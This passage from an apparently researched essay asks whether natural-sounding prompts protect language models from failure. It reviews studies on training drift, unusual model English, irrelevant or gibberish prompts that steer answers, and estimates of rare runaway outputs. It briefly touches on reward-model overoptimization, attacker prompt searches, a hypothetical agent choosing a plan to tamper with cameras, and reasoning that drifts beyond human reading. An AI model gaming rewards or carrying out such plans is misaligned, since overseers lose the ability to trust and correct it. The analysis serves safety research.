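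They had to supply that preference in other ways. They gave no reward for an answer with a highly repetitive passage, even if the answer's conclusion was correct, and they tracked the share of rare tokens as a warning sign. They did not penalize the model for drifting from earlier versions of itself, because in early tests a penalty based on the slightly older versions that had written the answers made the answers grow longer and longer. They relied on a separate limit on each update instead.

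So training can make off-distribution text more common without an attacker. But this is poor evidence that training finds inputs that exploit a learned concept, because the stray tokens did not increase the reward. They became more likely only because they appeared alongside correct answers, and a checker scored those answers rather than a learned measure of quality. Overoptimization of reward models is a better example of training that exploits a learned score.

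### English that people rarely write

Optimization can also change a model's language while leaving it readable. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They counted features that make text harder to process, including nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), strings of three or more nouns, and verbs that normally need a living subject but are given a lifeless one, such as a conversation that eats its own tail.

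All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more of these inanimate subjects, and more rare word combinations, than people did in film subtitles, posts on a question-and-answer site and student essays. Clark and colleagues describe many of the models' constructions as grammatical English but out-of-distribution for human language. They also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which made most of the unusual features rarer. This is weaker evidence, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote it.

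They suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers but not clear ones, combined with pressure to be brief. To test this, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, and gave it less reward for longer sentences. Every event had a longer and a shorter correct version, such as with or without an optional "that". People use both, depending on the context. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, even the mildest length penalty made the model choose the short version over 98% of the time in the "that" constructions it had practiced. When training also penalized moving away from the starting model, the shift was more gradual.

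The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions, so the experiment is only weak evidence of a general tendency to compress. It also used a model with just 1.5 billion parameters, and Clark and colleagues couldn't observe frontier models during training. Pressure to be brief does occur in real training, since Washbourne and colleagues rewarded shorter correct answers in all but the last stage of ZAYA1-8B's reinforcement learning.

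None of this text is nearly as strange as "sequelsStationrough", and it doesn't make readers or models give a chosen answer. But it shows that "ordinary language" isn't fixed. An agent that works on a program for hours reads its own earlier messages as well as the user's, so some of what it reads has already drifted from human writing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, so the drift isn't inevitable.

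### Irrelevant instructions

Two other studies from 2026 deliberately sampled strange prompts. They give some idea of how much searching it takes to find such prompts, but not of how often people type them.

Batorski and colleagues searched for instructions unrelated to the task and compared them with seven generic instructions, such as telling the model to reason step by step or to reread the question. On Qwen3.5-27B, the irrelevant prompts averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, while the best generic instruction averaged 60%. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came within about a point of the best alternative but didn't beat it.

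They also tried gibberish on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Nonsense made up 65% to 90% of each prompt, and the rest was a little plain English about answering directly and how to lay out the last line. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Best of seven generic instructions | Irrelevant but readable | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
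| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

Only the largest model clearly benefited, and it did about equally well with gibberish and readable prompts. The few plain words may explain much of the benefit, since both kinds of prompt contained them. A prompt made of those words alone would be the natural control. The comparison also somewhat favors the generic instructions, because it uses the best of seven, chosen after the results were known.

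Gibberish was much worse at conveying a specific instruction. When the aim was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose the first option, readable prompts that never stated this aim succeeded 99.7% of the time, a direct command 92.2% and gibberish 56.7%. Batorski and colleagues had told the model that wrote the readable prompts to hint at the aim, with phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". When the aim was to make the same model answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, a direct command succeeded 66% of the time and prompts that hinted at the aim 15%.

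The search tried only about 100 prompts, starting with 24 and adding 24 in each of three rounds, far fewer than a typical token search. Wording that changes a large model's scores by several points is therefore probably not rare. A company that tests a hundred personalities for its chatbot and keeps the one with the best results is running much the same search, perhaps without realizing it. But the published scores are for the winning prompts, so they don't show how much a typical irrelevant instruction affects scores.

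### Estimating rare failures

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tried to measure how often strange strings cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Measuring this probability requires a defined source of prompts, so they wrote a program to generate them. It draws a random point, converts it into a sequence of vectors, and replaces each vector with the nearest token in another model's vocabulary. The resulting strings are not normal sentences.

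Simple sampling would need a huge number of prompts to catch a rare failure. Their program instead keeps the prompts that drew the most extreme answers, generates variations on them that are at least as extreme, and repeats this until it reaches the chosen threshold. If it keeps a fraction p₀ each time, the estimated probability after k rounds is

p = p₀ᵏ · (share of the final group that passes the threshold).

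For example, if three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and 20% of the final group pass, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. With simple sampling, it would take about 5,000 prompts to find one such case. Eshra and colleagues got estimates from as few as 200 prompts. They found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they tested only for excessive length.

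The probabilities varied widely between the tested models and with the vocabulary that supplied the strings. Eshra and colleagues state that the figures do not estimate how common these failures are in deployment. Estimating that would also require knowing how often real prompts resemble the artificial ones. If 1 in 1,000 artificial strings caused a runaway answer, and 1 in a million real prompts resembled them, those prompts would account for about one runaway answer per billion real prompts.

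Even rare failures can matter for a service with many users. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a million, but a service that handles 100 million prompts will produce it about 100 times. Eshra and colleagues mention a forecast by researchers at Anthropic that severe behaviors too rare to be noticed in testing may become important at that scale. The claim that ordinary use stays on-distribution is about what usually happens, so it offers little reassurance if a single failure would be catastrophic, though a runaway answer mostly just costs money.

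### Users, attackers and optimizers

Staying on-distribution is mostly a real protection when users aren't trying to break the model. They will occasionally type a glitch token or paste in something odd, but these inputs have no special connection to the model's worst errors. The danger comes from selecting strings *because* the model misjudges them, which users rarely do. Improbability alone doesn't make a string dangerous. For example, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish found by search correctly gave random tokens a low score.

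The rarity of unnatural prompts in ordinary use does not protect a model from an attacker who searches for them. Developers can block very improbable text, but this would also block some legitimate material and would not stop readable prompts that mislead a model. Such attacks are a real security problem, but they provide little evidence about how models behave when there is no attacker.

The fragility argument depends on a third source, an optimizer that is not designed to fool anyone. Whether such an optimizer finds working gibberish depends on how it generates candidates. Suppose an agent writes a million short plans and carries out the one with the highest score. If it samples the plans from a language model, and each has a one in 25 trillion chance of being working gibberish, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that any of the million is working gibberish is about one in 25 million.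 This low probability does not apply to an agent that finds its plan by following the gradient of the score.

But an agent that is protected from gibberish can still choose a junk plan. In the example where one plan in 10,000 was junk, the junk didn't have to look strange. A plan to tamper with the cameras could be written entirely in fluent sentences with normal perplexity. I think this is the main weakness of the on-distribution reply. It works best against inputs that people would catch anyway, and it doesn't help with readable plans whose flaws the score doesn't reflect.

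Training is harder to classify because it changes what counts as on-distribution for the model. At first, a model's answers resemble its training text. Each round of rewards then changes what it writes, and the next round builds on those changes. A string 2.5 billion times less probable than an ordinary prompt would need only about 31 doublings to become equally probable. Most gibberish would never begin to grow more probable, because rewards strengthen only what the model already writes, but the stray tokens in ZAYA1-8B's reasoning had already appeared by chance.

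During training, developers have to keep a model's text close to ordinary language, either by penalizing outputs that differ from the starting model's or by checking what the model writes. This is easier for text that people read, because readers notice when prose becomes hard to follow. Far fewer people read the long reasoning a model produces before an answer, so the language there could become much more unusual before anyone objected.
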